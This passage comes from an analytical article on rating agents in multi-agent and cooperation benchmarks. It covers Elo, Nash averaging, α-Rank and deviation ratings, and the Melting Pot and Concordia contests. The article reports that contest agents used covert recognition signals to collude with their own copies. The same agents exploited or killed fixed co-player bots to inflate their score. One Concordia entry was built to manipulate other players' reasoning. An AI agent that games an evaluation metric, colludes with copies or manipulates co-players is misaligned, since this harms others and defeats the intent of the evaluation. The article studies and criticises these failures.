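3. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from that equilibrium. If p_j is the probability of agent j, the rating of agent i is the sum of A_ij × p_j over all j.

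In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a probability of 1/3, and all three ratings are 0. When a second copy of C enters, the two copies get 1/6 each and all four ratings are still 0, so the method is clone-invariant. If one agent has better than even odds against every other, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that agent, and the others' ratings depend on how badly they lose to it.

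Small changes in the results can still change a rating substantially. In one example, Balduzzi and colleagues combine a three-agent cycle with an ordinary ranking and gradually strengthen the ranking. At a certain strength, the equilibrium jumps to the first agent alone and the second agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5, the equivalent of about 260 Elo points.

The method also works for agents that perform tasks alone. One manager then chooses an agent, and the other chooses the tasks on which that agent does worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one agent. Some programs had appeared better than humans, but under Nash averaging humans tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs of the time. They also warned that the method is adversarial, and that an evaluator may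 have good reasons to weight the tasks differently.

That adversarial view makes the method a poor fit for cooperation. On head-to-head results from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Nash averaging ranks always defect first because it never loses. (A 100% win rate has infinite log-odds, so an evaluator would need to cap it, but any cap gives the same order.) Extra copies of tit for tat no longer affect the ratings, and neither do the points tit for tat earns when playing itself.

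Treating the co-players as tasks takes the actual returns into account, but the manager who wants the agents to do badly then picks always defect as the co-player every time. Over ten rounds against it, always defect collects 10 points and tit for tat collects 9, so always defect ranks first again. If the evaluator first rescales the returns with each co-player to run from 0 to 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with the Atari scores, the two agents tie.

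### Two test games

Other methods apply equilibrium ideas to games in which both players can gain. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. A rating based on that equilibrium scores each move against a defector, giving 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

The second test is a ten-round meta-game in which each player chooses either tit for tat or always defect:

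| | Other chooses tit for tat | Other chooses always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **Always defect** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself. Switching to always defect against tit for tat lowers a player's return from 30 to 14, and switching to tit for tat against always defect lowers it from 10 to 9. Both matching pairs are therefore equilibria. There is a third equilibrium in which each player chooses tit for tat with probability 1/17, which leaves the other player indifferent between the two strategies. Here is what each strategy earns on average against an opponent from each equilibrium:

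| Equilibrium | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose tit for tat** | 30 | 14 |
| **Both choose always defect** | 9 | 10 |
| **Each chooses tit for tat with probability 1/17** | 10.2 | 10.2 |

With the same payoffs, tit for tat ranks first, last or tied, depending on which equilibrium the rating uses. The choice of equilibrium matters much less in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. A rating method for mixed-motive games needs either a rule for choosing an equilibrium or a way to rate players without choosing one.

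### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (2019) does without one by modelling evolution. In the description in *α^α-Rank* (2019), each player's place in the game has a population of agents that all use the same strategy. Occasionally a member tries a different strategy, which may spread through its population. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, give the probability of such a switch as

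η × (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)).

Here d is the change in the switching player's payoff, m is the population size, and α sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. The factor η is 1 divided by the number of possible switches. When d is zero, the probability is η/m. In the long run, the process spends a fixed share of its time at each combination of strategies, and these shares are the ratings. Rock, paper and scissors each get a rating of 0.33.

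In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each switch to defection raises the switching player's payoff, so for large α the process spends nearly all its time at mutual defection. In the ten-round meta-game, it spends longer at mutual tit for tat than at mutual defection, because a player who leaves mutual tit for tat loses 16 points and one who leaves mutual defection loses only 1. By the formula, the ratio of the two times is e^(15α(m − 1)), which is about 1,600 with α = 0.01 and populations of 50.

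This advantage depends on how α-Rank treats harmful switches. Its theory concerns the limit of infinite α, where harmful switches never happen. Mutual tit for tat and mutual defection are then both permanent, so the result depends on where the process starts. Rowland and colleagues note that evaluators avoid this by using a large but finite α, or by slightly altering the infinite case. If the alteration gives every harmful switch the same small probability, a switch that loses 16 points is as likely as one that loses 1, and the process spends half its time in each outcome.

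Random variation in the returns makes this harder still. With infinite α, the method uses only the direction of each payoff difference, but every direction must be right. Rowland and colleagues prove a bound on how many matches are enough. For the ten-round game, with returns between 0 and 50, the bound is about 29,000 matches of each pairing for 95% confidence. It is large because one of the differences is a single point, and that difference makes mutual defection an equilibrium. The bound covers the worst case, and they also give procedures that stop sampling once a comparison is clear.

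### Payoff ratings

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) replaces the Nash equilibrium with a broader concept, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution and tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing to a strategy of their own before the draw. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently.

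A mediator can help when players need to coordinate. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. Each gets 3 at their favourite, 2 at the other, and nothing if they go separately. The mediator can toss a coin and send both to the same concert, for an average of 2.5 each. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, they average only 1.2 each.

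The *payoff rating* of a strategy a is its average payoff on the occasions when the mediator recommends it:

r(a) = sum over b of G(a, b) × σ(b | a),

where b stands for the strategies of all the other players, G(a, b) is the player's payoff, and σ(b | a) is the probability of b given that the mediator recommended a. The formula works for any number of players. To choose among equilibria, Marris and colleagues start from the strictest one, in which even the most tempting departure costs as much as possible. They then relax it very slightly and take the most evenly spread distribution, so that every strategy has some probability and therefore a rating.

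One test used football's 2018/19 Premier League season as a game in which each player chooses a club. Liverpool beat every club except Manchester City, while Manchester City drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea, Crystal Palace and Leicester also formed a cycle. The method therefore put Leicester and Crystal Palace, two mid-table clubs, level with Manchester City at the top. The method is meant to treat cycles this way, but the result may seem odd to readers who expect a rating to reflect results against the whole league.

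In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium puts all its probability on mutual defection, so defecting again ranks first. In the ten-round game, a player who commits to tit for tat loses 1 point whenever the mediator would have chosen mutual defection, and a player who commits to always defecting loses 16 points whenever it would have chosen mutual tit for tat. The strictest equilibrium makes the two expected losses equal by giving mutual defection a probability of 16/17 and mutual tit for tat 1/17.

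Tit for tat gets a rating close to 30 and always defect gets one close to 10, even though the mediator nearly always recommends defection. The mediator gives both players the same recommendation, so the method compares tit for tat's score against reciprocators with always defect's score against defectors. The 14 points that always defect would collect from tit for tat barely affect the ratings. The rating therefore rewards cooperation within a matched pair, and a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a strategy scores well against a mix of opponents.

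Copies are again a problem here, because the maximum-entropy rule spreads probability over strategies regardless of whether they differ. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with two strategies, A and B. The most even mixture gives each a probability of 1/2, but if there are nine copies of B, A gets only 1/10. Nash averaging avoids this problem because it deals only with zero-sum games, in which the managers' equilibrium adjusts for the copies. In other games, a shift in the mixture can change which equilibrium the rule selects and therefore the ratings. The paper proposes a different measure of spread, *affinity entropy*, which treats two strategies as the same if they earn the same payoffs against everything the other players might do.

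### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, remove the need to select one equilibrium. They describe their method as the first clone-invariant rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It rates a strategy by how much a player would gain, on average, by committing to it instead of following the mediator:

δ(a′) = sum over all combinations (a, b) of σ(a, b) × [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)].

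In an equilibrium, δ is never positive. The method finds the distribution that minimizes the largest δ over all players and strategies. The strategies that attain this largest value receive it as their rating. The method then holds those ratings fixed and repeats the calculation for the remaining strategies until each has a rating. Several distributions can give the same values of δ, so there is no need to choose among them. Copying a strategy only repeats an existing δ, so it doesn't change the largest value.

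In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, both players lose 8 points if they choose the same move, and the other payoffs favour rock. A plain average over opponents rates rock at −2.21 and scissors at −3.46. If the evaluator fills the test with strategies that mostly play paper, the average ranks scissors first instead. The deviation ratings are equal in both cases.

Marris and colleagues also applied the method to language models, using August 2024 results from the 18 tasks in LiveBench. In their three-player game, two players each choose a model and the third chooses a task. Each of the first two players receives their model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The third receives the size of the gap, and so favours tasks that separate the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each strong on a different task. Elo and plain averages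 produced nearly identical ratings, without this four-way tie.

These results concern cycles and specialists, not cooperation. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the definition gives defecting a rating of 0, because a player who commits to defecting never does worse than one who follows the mediator. That rating stays at 0 only if the mediator always recommends mutual defection. A player who commits to cooperating then scores 1 point less than one who follows the mediator, so cooperating gets a rating of −1.

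In the ten-round game, the two strategies tie. Let x be the probability of mutual tit for tat and z the probability of mutual defection. The unmatched pairs should have zero probability, since any probability on them raises the values of δ. Then δ is −z for tit for tat and −16x for always defect. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 1/17 and z = 16/17, so both strategies have a rating of −16/17, or about −0.94.

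The method balances the losses in this way, and rates the strategies equally, in any game with two strategies and the same payoffs for both players where each strategy is strictly the best reply to itself. The tie therefore has little to do with how good the two strategies are. They also tie in matches of 1,000 rounds, although two tit for tat players then earn 3,000 points each and two defectors earn 1,000 each. Adding always cooperate to the ten-round game as a third strategy lowers the two tied ratings to −3.32 and puts always cooperate last with −6.04. In the distribution behind these ratings, the mediator pairs always defect with always cooperate about 60% of the time, so exploitation is part of the equilibrium the method selects.

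Marris and colleagues argue that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs, so the method should favour strategies that can earn a lot. The ten-round game is a counterexample. Its strictest equilibrium gives each player an average of 11.2 points, while mutual tit for tat would give each of them 30.

Their own simulation is also discouraging on this point, because getting closer to equilibrium did not make the players better off. They started with eight random strategies per player, then repeatedly rated them and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game that was not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did, but the average payoff fell by about the same amount under both methods.

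### Benefits to other players

Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings have a property called *offset invariance*, which they list as an advantage. This property matters a great deal for cooperation. If a player receives a bonus that depends only on what the other players do, no rating changes, because the player would get the same bonus whichever strategy they chose.

The benefit that one player's cooperation brings to another can be such a bonus. If each player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma gets an extra 100 points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation gives each player 103 points and mutual defection still gives each 1, but the deviation ratings remain −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The bonus does not affect α-Rank either, because its formula uses only the change in the switching player's own payoff. Payoff ratings can reflect the bonus when the mediator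 matches cooperators with one another, as in the ten-round game, but not in the one-shot game, where the equilibrium contains no cooperation.

The newer methods make ratings more consistent when agents form cycles or someone enters copies of an agent. They credit cooperation only to the extent that it raises the agent's own payoff, as it does when two tit-for-tat players meet. To count benefits to others in their own right, an evaluator has to include them in the payoffs before computing ratings.

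## Scoring agents against fixed co-players: Melting Pot

Elo and the equilibrium methods compare agents with one another, so a new entrant can change everyone's rating. In Melting Pot, the suite of test games that Leibo and colleagues published in 2021, every agent plays with the same fixed co-players, and its main score is the average return it collects. An agent's score therefore doesn't depend on who else enters. Because the scores are based on returns rather than wins and losses, they also show how much better one agent did than another.

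A public contest in 2023 used this score to measure how well agents cooperate. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, who helped to run the contest, report the results in *Melting Pot Contest* (2024) and conclude that the score rewarded some antisocial play.

### How a test works

Leibo and colleagues explain the aim with the example of self-driving cars. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and either way they have to work well alongside human drivers and other makes of car. Melting Pot therefore tests agents in groups with other agents, in varying proportions.

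Each test starts from a *substrate*, which is the map and rules of a game, such as Clean Up, without any players. Researchers can train agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, then submit a *focal population* of one or more agents. The evaluator gives some seats in the game to these agents and fills the rest from a *background population* of bots that the agents did not meet in training. The substrate, the bots and the number of seats for each population make up a *scenario*. Because the agents already know the map, the scenario mainly tests how they deal with unfamiliar players.

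A scenario is in *resident mode* when focal agents outnumber bots. This mode tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots join it. In *visitor mode*, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to work out how they behave. In one such scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that all plant green ones, and the four do best by going along with green. The 2021 version also had a *universalization mode*, in which copies of a single agent fill every seat. This revealed agents that had come to rely on a division of labour. In a game about chemical reactions, one group did well together, but copies of one of its members did badly.

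The evaluator draws each focal agent independently, so a team is not guaranteed to have one cleaner and four apple pickers. The agents have to work out their roles during the episode.

### How the bots are built

Designers first decide how a bot should behave, then reward it for the relevant events in the game. This is easier than the focal agents' task, because the designers can use information about events and other players that the focal agents have to infer from what they see on the screen.

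When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, designers train a neural network to pursue any of several goals on command and write a short script that switches between the goals. They used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only when other players are cleaning.

Training partners can also shape a bot's behaviour. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a bot that received only the game's normal reward but became aggressive because its training partners got a bonus for shooting other players. Finally, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes with each candidate and discard any bot that doesn't behave as they intended.

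### Per-capita focal return

Suppose a scenario has N players, of whom m are focal. Let c_i be 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and let E[R_i] be the player's expected return. The score is

per-capita focal return = (1/m) × sum over all N players of c_i × E[R_i].

If three focal agents in Clean Up pick 40, 50 and 60 apples while four bots pick 10 each, the per-capita focal return is 50, and it would still be 50 if the bots had picked none.

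Agapiou and colleagues say they left the bots' returns out of the main score because they wanted one measure for the whole suite, which includes zero-sum games, where all returns always sum to zero. This reason does not apply to the 2023 contest, whose games were all mixed-motive. Like Leibo and colleagues, they also suggested recording the bots' returns as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots might indicate harm to people.

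Returns in different games have different scales, so the contest converted them into normalised scores:

normalised score = (return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline).

The baselines included an agent that moves at random, several standard learning algorithms, and *exploiters*, which are agents trained on the test scenario itself to maximise their own return. A score above 1 means the submission beat the best baseline.

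The baselines are sometimes poor reference points. In the game Coins, the random agent does so badly that every trained agent gets a high normalised score, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. In a Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. A selfish learner does badly in that scenario because an agent on its own side has to clean.

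### What the contest meant by cooperation

Trivedi and colleagues define *cooperative intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", with many kinds of co-players and in many environments. Social welfare is again the sum of all returns. The number they attach to the definition is

cooperative intelligence = average per-capita focal return over scenarios drawn from P,

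where P is a distribution over scenarios that are supposed to call for cooperation.

The definition includes both achieving one's goals and promoting welfare, but the formula measures only the first. Whether scores also reflect welfare therefore depends on the choice of scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues say they used only scenarios in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. That isn't quite enough, because a high score is a sign of cooperation only if promoting social welfare is the only way, or at least the best way, to get one.

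Several of the organisers' published practice scenarios do not meet this condition. In one, a single agent visits seven bots that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each defection lowers the pair's total, but Agapiou and colleagues state that the agent earns the most by always defecting. They add that an agent wouldn't know in advance that the bots never retaliate, so it has reason to be cautious. The contestants, however, could prepare for this scenario because they had the practice list.

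In a Clean Up scenario, four bots clean the river constantly, whatever the three visitors do. The visitors help the group most by eating apples, which is also the selfish choice, so a high score there does not distinguish a cooperative agent from a freeloader.

Other scenarios suit the purpose better. In three of the six practice scenarios for the prisoner's dilemma, the bots cooperate until one, two or three defections have occurred, then defect for the rest of the episode. An agent has to cooperate most of the time to get a high return from these bots.

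### The 2023 contest

The organisers chose four substrates:

| Substrate | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | 7 | Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns nothing |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** | 8 | Players collect green items to cooperate or red items to defect, then meet in pairs |
| **Territory: Rooms** | 9 | Players earn points from walls they have painted and can break into each other's rooms |
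| **Allelopathic Harvest** | 16 | Berries ripen faster when most plants have the same colour, but players prefer different colours |

In Allelopathic Harvest, the 348 plants start evenly divided among red, green and blue. A berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour, so replanting everything in one colour triples the overall ripening rate. Players get 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. A player who prefers green would average about 1.3 points a berry from the even mixture and only 1 from an all-red field, but the red field produces three times as many berries. Players therefore score more if they agree on a colour, even one that isn't their favourite, but each side wants its own colour chosen and would rather eat than plant.

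More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for the 22 practice scenarios, whose bots they could inspect. The organisers used 51 hidden scenarios in the final. Before it, teams had ten days to test their agents on 12 of these and adjust the agents in response to the scores, without seeing the bots' code. Almost a quarter of the final test was therefore not entirely new to the teams.

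In the final, 23 teams each chose up to three submissions to run on all 51 scenarios, and the organisers ranked each team by its best submission. They ran each submission for 80 episodes per scenario, except for eight weaker submissions, which they ran for 20 (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the high score*).

Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, beating the best baseline. Some trained agents with reinforcement learning, some wrote rules by hand, and others combined the two. The confidence intervals of the top 12 teams barely overlapped, so chance probably had little effect on their order.

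The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no learning. It wrote a separate program for each substrate, watched how the program performed and kept adjusting it. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the rules of the four games are fairly easy to understand. Even so, the top two teams ranked highly because they did well in a few substrates, and they did very badly in others.

The winning entry used a crude program for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player starts with one red and one green item, and defects more strongly the larger its share of red. The winner's agents picked up red items whenever they could see any, and after collecting two of one colour they approached the nearest available player, whether it was a bot or one of their own copies. If two of these agents met holding three red items and one green each, they would get about 1.7 points each, compared with about 2.7 if they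 each held three green and one red.

### How the agents treated outsiders

Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of the top 12 teams' agents with those of the bots in the same games. Teams whose agents earned high returns often left the bots with low ones. The problem was worst for hand-written programs.

Bots can earn low returns without being exploited, because some of them attack or defect, and an agent that defends itself will reduce their returns. Videos of the games and the teams' descriptions of their programs are stronger evidence of exploitation.

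#### Territory

Each player in Territory starts in its own room and claims walls by painting them. Once the paint dries, a wall earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per time step. Players also have a zapping beam. Two hits permanently destroy a wall, and two hits on a player remove that player for the rest of the episode and free all its walls for others to claim.

The contest gave agents no way to send each other messages, but they could see what others did. The winning program used this as follows:

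1. At the start, every agent turns on the spot and fires its paint in a fixed sequence. A neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a bot.
2. The agent claims any walls it can reach that are unclaimed or belong to a bot. From step 70, it breaks through walls to find more.
3. If it can reach a bot, it tries to get the bot within firing range while staying out of the bot's range. It also keeps track of when the bot last fired, because the beam takes time to recharge.
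4. When two agents meet for the first time, they fire paint to identify themselves. Any player that fires paint more than eight times counts as a bot, since an agent has only eight other players to greet.

Another team, called rookie, used a different signal: its agents began by painting only the middle of the wall on each side, and they treated any player that did the same as a friend. The team wrote that players in this game should be "extremely aggressive", but that fighting among its own agents was harmful.

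In one video, two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory between them. The practice scenarios with a single bot used either a very aggressive bot or one that did nothing. The winner's rules sent its agents after any bot they could reach, whatever the bot had done, though killing the aggressive one might count as self-defence.

#### Clean Up

The winning program's agents walked to the west wall and lined up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became full-time apple pickers. One cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other left if it had seen three. So the agents could stop cleaning when bots came to help.

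A team called monkey_king also lined up its agents and assigned roles based on how many there were. With three agents, for example, one cleaned and two ate.

Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which the bots clean if one focal agent does. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then left to eat apples. Two bots could keep each other cleaning after the agents had left, because each would see the other cleaning.

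Trivedi and colleagues do not regard leaving the cleaning to bots as necessarily antisocial, which seems fair. Somebody has to clean, and Agapiou and colleagues say that apples grow fastest when two players clean at once. If two bots do the work, the group may collect as many apples as it would under a fairer arrangement, although the bots get fewer of them.

#### The prisoner's dilemma

In this game, the Rookie team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another and to cooperate weakly with bots or defect against them. MeltingTeam also thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the rest, but it couldn't find a way to tell the two groups apart using only the images. So it trained agents that cooperated with everyone, which gave a higher average score than defecting against everyone.

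### Why the score allows this

In the formula, every bot has c_i = 0, so its return doesn't count toward the score. If a focal agent takes 5 points from a bot, the focal agents' total return rises by 5, which raises the score. If it takes 5 points from another focal agent, one return rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, so the score stays the same.

The focal agents therefore form a team with a common interest in their average return. They do best by cooperating fully with one another and taking whatever they can from everyone else, provided they can tell the two groups apart. They can all run the same program, so their designer can build in a signal that lets them recognise one another.

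A small example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose five focal agents and three unconditional cooperators play the prisoner's dilemma, and each pair meets once:

| What the focal agents do | Average focal return | Average bot return | Total of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate with everyone** | 21 | 21 | 168 |
| **Defect against everyone** | 19 | 6 | 113 |
| **Cooperate with each other, defect against bots** | 27 | 6 | 153 |

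Agents that defect against everyone score lower than agents that cooperate with everyone, because they also hurt one another. The contest's measure ranks agents highest if they can tell one another from the fixed co-players, cooperate among themselves and defect against the co-players. However, this policy leaves the eight players with 15 fewer points than cooperating with everyone would.

Bots that retaliate can eliminate the incentive to defect against them. If each pair meets ten times and the bots play tit for tat, a focal agent that cooperates with everyone gets 210 points, while one that cooperates with other focal agents but always defects against the bots gets 162. In Territory, however, an agent can permanently remove a bot, which then can't retaliate.

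A few outlier episodes could also have produced the ranking by raising some teams' averages. Trivedi and colleagues checked this with the *interquartile mean*, which drops the highest- and lowest-scoring quarters of episodes and averages the rest. The teams stayed in the same order, but their scores moved much closer together.

Averaging only the middle half of the episodes makes the ranking more credible as a ranking of focal returns, but it does not address exploitation, because the average still does not include how the bots fare. If agents eliminate a bot in every episode, the middle half contains as much exploitation as the rest.

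### Would the organisers' remedies work?

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest. They proposed changes to the ranking, the scenarios and the measures of welfare.

**Hand-written programs exploited the bots more than trained agents did.** The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not planned for hand-written rules. The assumption makes some sense, because an agent that trains only with copies of itself never meets outsiders and so cannot learn to treat them differently.

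But a designer can teach agents the same behaviour by choosing their rewards. The team Tess-v1 trained its Territory agents with 1 point for killing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. In most of its training games, one agent explored the map while the others stood still. MeltingTeam also rewarded its Territory agents for shooting others. Banning hand-written programs would remove the worst cases from this contest but leave the incentive to exploit bots.

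Because the contest ranks teams by their average score, a team could win by doing very well in a few substrates. Suppose team A scores 4 in Territory and 0.4 in each of the other three substrates, while team B scores 1.2 in all four. A wins with an average of 1.3 to B's 1.2. The organisers suggest ranking teams separately in each substrate, which would fix this problem by putting B ahead in three of the four. A would still rank first in Territory, even if it got its 4 by eliminating bots.

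They also concluded that the hidden scenarios had been too similar to the practice ones, and recommended more variety. More variety should hurt programs tuned to known situations. It would do less against recognition signals, which work whatever bots are present, unless the bots happen to imitate them.

Tešić and colleagues similarly found from the contest data that higher-scoring entries did better in scenarios that did not particularly require cooperation.

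**A single measure did not discourage antisocial behaviour.** The organisers recommend using several measures of social welfare. This comes closest to addressing the cause, because the bots' returns would then count towards the evaluation. Leibo and colleagues had already reported evidence in 2021 that focal returns and benefits to others can diverge. They trained some agents to maximise the whole group's return. On average, the bots did better with these agents than with selfish ones, but the selfish agents had higher focal scores overall.

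The choice of welfare measure matters a great deal. Imagine eight focal agents and one peaceful bot in Territory, each with ten walls, so that each earns 10 points every 100 steps. The agents then break into the bot's room, destroying two walls on the way, remove the bot and divide the remaining 88 walls equally:

| Points per 100 steps | Average focal return | Total of all nine | Lowest return |
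|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone keeps their own room** | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| **The agents remove the bot** | 11 | 88 | 0 |

The total return, which is how the contest defines social welfare, falls by only about 2%. It would not fall at all if the agents could get in without damaging any walls. But the lowest return drops to zero, and so does the product of all the returns, known as Nash welfare. Trivedi and colleagues mention both alternatives and say they used the total for simplicity.

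Counting the bots' returns can also penalise reasonable behaviour. When a bot always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, both the total and the bot's return are higher if the agent keeps cooperating than if it defects in reply. An agent that lets itself be exploited therefore scores better on both measures, although the organisers wanted agents that antisocial players could not easily exploit. A sensible evaluation would have to account for how each bot behaves.

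The idle bots in Territory are a harder case because they never paint a wall, so they earn nothing whether they are alive or dead. If the agents paint a bot's room, the bot's return stays at zero and the total rises by the same amount whether they shoot the bot or leave it alone. An evaluator can't distinguish the two cases with any of these measures and would have to look at what the agents did.

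## Elo and voting rules in the 2024 Concordia contest

A year after the Melting Pot contest, several of its organisers ran a similar one for agents built on language models. They kept the fixed co-players and hidden scenarios but ranked the entries by Elo instead of average return. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and recalculates the rankings with several voting rules. The order of the agents changed a good deal with the co-players they met, and also with the method of combining the results.

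### How the contest worked

Concordia is a software framework for text-based games that work much like tabletop role-playing games. A language model called the game master describes the situation to each player. The players reply in free text with their intended actions, and the game master determines what happens. A reward model, also built on a language model, then turns the outcome into a score for each player.

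Every agent in the contest ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Contestants wrote only the *scaffolding*, the code around the model that stores memories, does arithmetic and writes its prompts. One agent, for example, had the model give each possible action a loss from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. The shared model and a limit on the number of calls to it kept teams from winning by spending more.

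The organisers used five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation | Source of tension |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or another short game | Promises made while talking do not bind anyone |
| **Pub Coordination** | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Everyone wants company but prefers a different pub |
| **Haggling** | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | A sale helps both sides, but each wants a better price |
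| **Labor Collective Action** | Workers decide each day whether to strike | Enough strikers win a raise for all, but only those who work get the day's wage |
| **State Formation** | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Both need the defence, and each has its own residents to satisfy |

The contest attracted 197 people, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. During development, entrants could test an agent once a day on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 hidden scenarios with the same five substrates as the public ones, but different co-players, places, times and numbers of players. As in Melting Pot, the entrant's agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

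The five best submissions then played one another and a ready-made baseline, the rational agent, in a cross-play round that decided the prizes. Smith and colleagues refer to six finalists when they count the baseline and five when they don't.

### The intended score and the score used

Smith and colleagues describe an ideal way to score cooperation. A substrate's designers divide the players' strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. An agent's score in a scenario depends on the proportion of all players, including co-players, who cooperate. This avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's.

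The contest used each agent's own return instead. Smith and colleagues justify this by the choice of scenarios, which they call *cooperation-eliciting*, meaning that an agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. The call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, had the same gap between aim and measure. It repeated the Melting Pot contest's definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare, but specified a ranking by average returns.

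A small example shows when the two scores agree. Suppose five workers each earn 2 points for a day's work and nothing for a day on strike. If at least four strike, all five get a raise worth 5. One of the workers is the agent under test and the other four are bots:

| | Agent's return | Share of workers on strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Three bots strike, agent strikes** | 5 | 4/5 |
| **Three bots strike, agent works** | 2 | 3/5 |
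| **Four bots strike, agent strikes** | 5 | 5/5 |
| **Four bots strike, agent works** | 7 | 4/5 |

With three striking bots, the agent's choice decides whether anyone gets the raise, so striking increases both its own return and the share of cooperators. With four, the raise is certain, and an agent that keeps working gets it on top of the day's wage, which increases its own return but lowers the share of cooperators. The strike is a cooperation-eliciting scenario only if the bots need the agent's help to win the raise.

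Smith and colleagues' description allows for such cases. They write that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's return. They also say the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour, and they deliberately included some co-players who offered no chance to cooperate. An agent that defends itself well against such co-players deserves credit, but an agent could also earn the same return by exploiting a naive one.

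Some contestants designed for the second possibility. One team described the contest as a zero-sum environment and had its agent, peace_agent, manipulate the other players' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form. The published rankings contain no agent of that name, so its success is unknown. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, the tactic that had worked well in Melting Pot, but it came 20th out of 26, counting the baseline. Sherlock, which tried to detect colluding agents, came 23rd.

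The ideal score also has a weakness, because it depends on what the co-players do. An agent that strikes while four bots keep working, whatever it does, gets only 1/5. Its score would have to be compared with those of other agents in the same scenario, just as returns are.

### Why the organisers used Elo

The substrates had randomised settings, which Smith and colleagues say made raw scores incomparable between agents and between scenarios. Elo uses only the winner of each comparison, so it does not require comparing scores across scenarios. However, comparing two agents' scores is still a problem unless both faced the same settings. If one merchant starts with cheaper fruit than another, for example, the result partly reflects the price of the fruit.

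For their statistical analysis, Smith and colleagues put the scores on a common scale anyway. They normalised them as in the Melting Pot contest, but used each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum as the limits instead of baseline agents' results. They consider these scores comparable across all scenarios and agents, and note that the Elo ranking closely matches the ranking by average normalised score, so the need for Elo is less clear than they suggest.

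They also don't define a win, and say only that Elo uses pairwise records of wins and losses. In the first stage, the entries played with the organisers' bots, so the comparisons were presumably parallel. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses parallel comparisons for Elo when agents perform the same tasks separately. In the cross-play round, the finalists played with one another, so the comparisons could also be head-to-head. The missing definition matters because the two methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

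In a survey after the contest, some contestants said one difficulty was that Elo scores sometimes did not match intuitive ideas of cooperation.

### The first-stage results

The average normalised score was 0.426, but scores varied widely between scenarios, and agents came close to 0.9 in one. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for improvement, but the average is hard to interpret without knowing what full cooperation would score. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, for example, a single player can get between 0 and 5, so mutual cooperation would score 0.6, mutual defection 0.2, and successful exploitation 1. Similarly, two merchants in a haggling game cannot both get their best possible price.

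The Elo ratings ranged from 1412 to 1588, with the rational agent 16th at 1477. MegaMind, first at 1588, has an expected score of only 52% against fluffyagent, second at 1577, and 73% even against the lowest-rated of the 26 agents.

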